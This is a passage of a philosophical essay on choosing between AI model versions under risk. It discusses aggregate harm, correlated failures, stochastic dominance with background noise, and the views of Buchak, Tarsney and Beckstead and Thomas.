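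**Concern for the total.** Over a million conversations, B gains 9.5 million points relative to A from better answers and loses 3 million from harms, so its total is 6.5 million points higher. Most of the people who received slightly better answers are not among the 50,000 who were harmed. Utilitarians accept such trade-offs, but people who think small benefits to some can't offset certain harms to others reject them.

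Total harm may also not grow in proportion to the number of failures. If B once reveals how to make a dangerous pathogen, revealing it again may do little further damage, so what matters is whether B ever fails. B is almost certain to fail at least once if its failures are independent, but has a 95% chance of never failing if they are shared. A developer facing this kind of harm should therefore prefer shared failures, while one who is risk-averse about total harm that does add up across failures should prefer independent ones.

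The two versions of B have the same distribution of outcomes across single responses, so a developer cannot distinguish them by calculating the mean or a dominance order from those responses. To distinguish them, the developer would have to treat the result of a whole deployment as one outcome.

### Risks that the choice doesn't affect

The third argument starts from first-order dominance itself. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove that if X and Y have finite means and the mean of X is higher, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that

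X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z.

The converse also holds, because no independent noise can do this for an option whose mean is equal or lower.

For any target t, the cumulative distribution function of Y + Z minus that of X + Z is a weighted average of F_Y − F_X, with weights given by the density of the noise Z. The total area under F_Y − F_X equals the mean of X minus the mean of Y, which is positive because X has the higher mean. If the noise is spread almost evenly over the range where the two distributions differ, the weighted average is also positive, so X + Z is less likely than Y + Z to fall below t.

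This is difficult because it has to work for every t, including targets far out in the tails. Normal noise fails if X has the lower worst outcome, as B does compared with A. Its density falls by a larger proportion with each unit of distance from the center, so X's worst outcome outweighs everything else in the far left tail. The noise must have no upper or lower limit, and its tails must thin out no faster than exponentially. Laplace noise can work because its density falls by the same proportion with each unit of distance.

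The noise also has to be large compared with the amounts at stake. Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 to make a bet with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $10 dominate not betting. They also give a recipe for noise that works for every pair of options whose outcomes fall within a fixed range and whose means differ by at least a given amount. For scores from 0 to 70 and a difference of at least 6.5 points (B's lead over A), the recipe gives noise with a standard deviation of about 5,400 points.

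Noise creates agreement partly by excluding people who would have disagreed. The most risk-averse people keep their original preferences. For someone with utility −exp(−k × score), independent noise multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same number, so the ranking stays the same as long as that number is finite. If the noise has thick enough tails and k is large enough, the number is infinite. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the definition of dominance no longer counts this person's preference.

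Pomatto and colleagues use the theorem to derive another argument for the mean. Suppose a rule gives every uncertain outcome a value and satisfies three conditions:

- A certain outcome of 1 has a value of 1.
- An outcome never has a lower value than one it first-order dominates.
- The value of the sum of two independent outcomes is the sum of their values.

They prove that, for outcomes whose moments are all finite, the only such rule is the mean. If X has a higher mean than Y, we can add noise Z to both so that X + Z dominates Y + Z. The value of X + Z is then at least that of Y + Z, and subtracting the value of Z from both leaves X at least as valuable as Y.

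The third condition is the contentious one, and Buchak's theory violates it. With r(p) = p², one of Samuelson's bets is worth −$25, but two together are worth −$12.50 rather than the −$50 obtained by adding their separate values, because a win on one can offset a loss on the other. A person who is risk-averse about the total has no reason to value each bet separately.

### Whether a developer faces enough background risk

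Tarsney applies similar results to ethics, proposing that a choice is rational if and only if no available alternative first-order dominates it. This seems too permissive because it appears to allow almost any attitude to risk. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also deeply uncertain about everything their choice doesn't affect, such as how many sentient beings exist elsewhere and how well their lives go. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty has thick tails, because we don't know how large the universe is, and giving any credence to a thick-tailed distribution makes our overall uncertainty thick-tailed.

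Suppose an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%. Tarsney assumes Laplace-distributed background uncertainty, with 95% confidence that the background value is within the equivalent of 500 lives of its centre. The option then stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%, which is almost the same threshold as for expected value.

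Buchak's rule must lead to the same choice in such cases, because it respects first-order dominance. Background risks cause another problem for the rule. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) find in *Risk writ large* that it becomes risk-seeking when the rest of a person's life is included in the Allais gambles in one natural way.

Whether a developer faces this kind of noise depends on what the developer cares about. Errors by an automatic grader don't count, because they change the recorded scores without changing what happens to anyone. The company's other profits and losses do change real outcomes, but they have limits, and if they depend on the same model, they aren't independent of its failures. The value of everything else in the world is a much better candidate if the developer wants to maximise total value.

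In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas consider it implausible that which act is best should depend partly on events in remote regions of space and time, which we can't affect.

Tarsney answers with the example of Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, usually thousands. The gamble then gives Methuselah a better chance of getting at least any given total, including 100, so he no longer has a reason to prefer the safe option.

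This argument is persuasive for someone who cares only about the final total. But a developer may feel a special responsibility for harm that its own product causes. Value elsewhere in the universe adds no noise to the amount of that harm, so B still doesn't dominate A by that measure.

Dominance can also fail to settle choices that involve rare catastrophes. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of saving one life and a probability p of causing 2,000 deaths. Rejecting it has the higher expected value if p is above 1 in 4,000. With the same Laplace background, rejecting it is dominant only if p is above about 1 in 333, and accepting it is dominant only if p is below about 1 in 54 million. Between those two dominance thresholds, Tarsney's proposal allows either choice.

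Wider background uncertainty narrows the range of probabilities that dominance leaves undecided. Tarsney suggests that our uncertainty about the value of the universe is on the scale of at least a billion lives. With that much uncertainty, dominance would rank options involving a risk of 2,000 deaths almost exactly as expected value does. But if the uncertainty were no wider than that, a catastrophe that killed billions would be as large as the uncertainty, and dominance would again leave a wide range of probabilities undecided.
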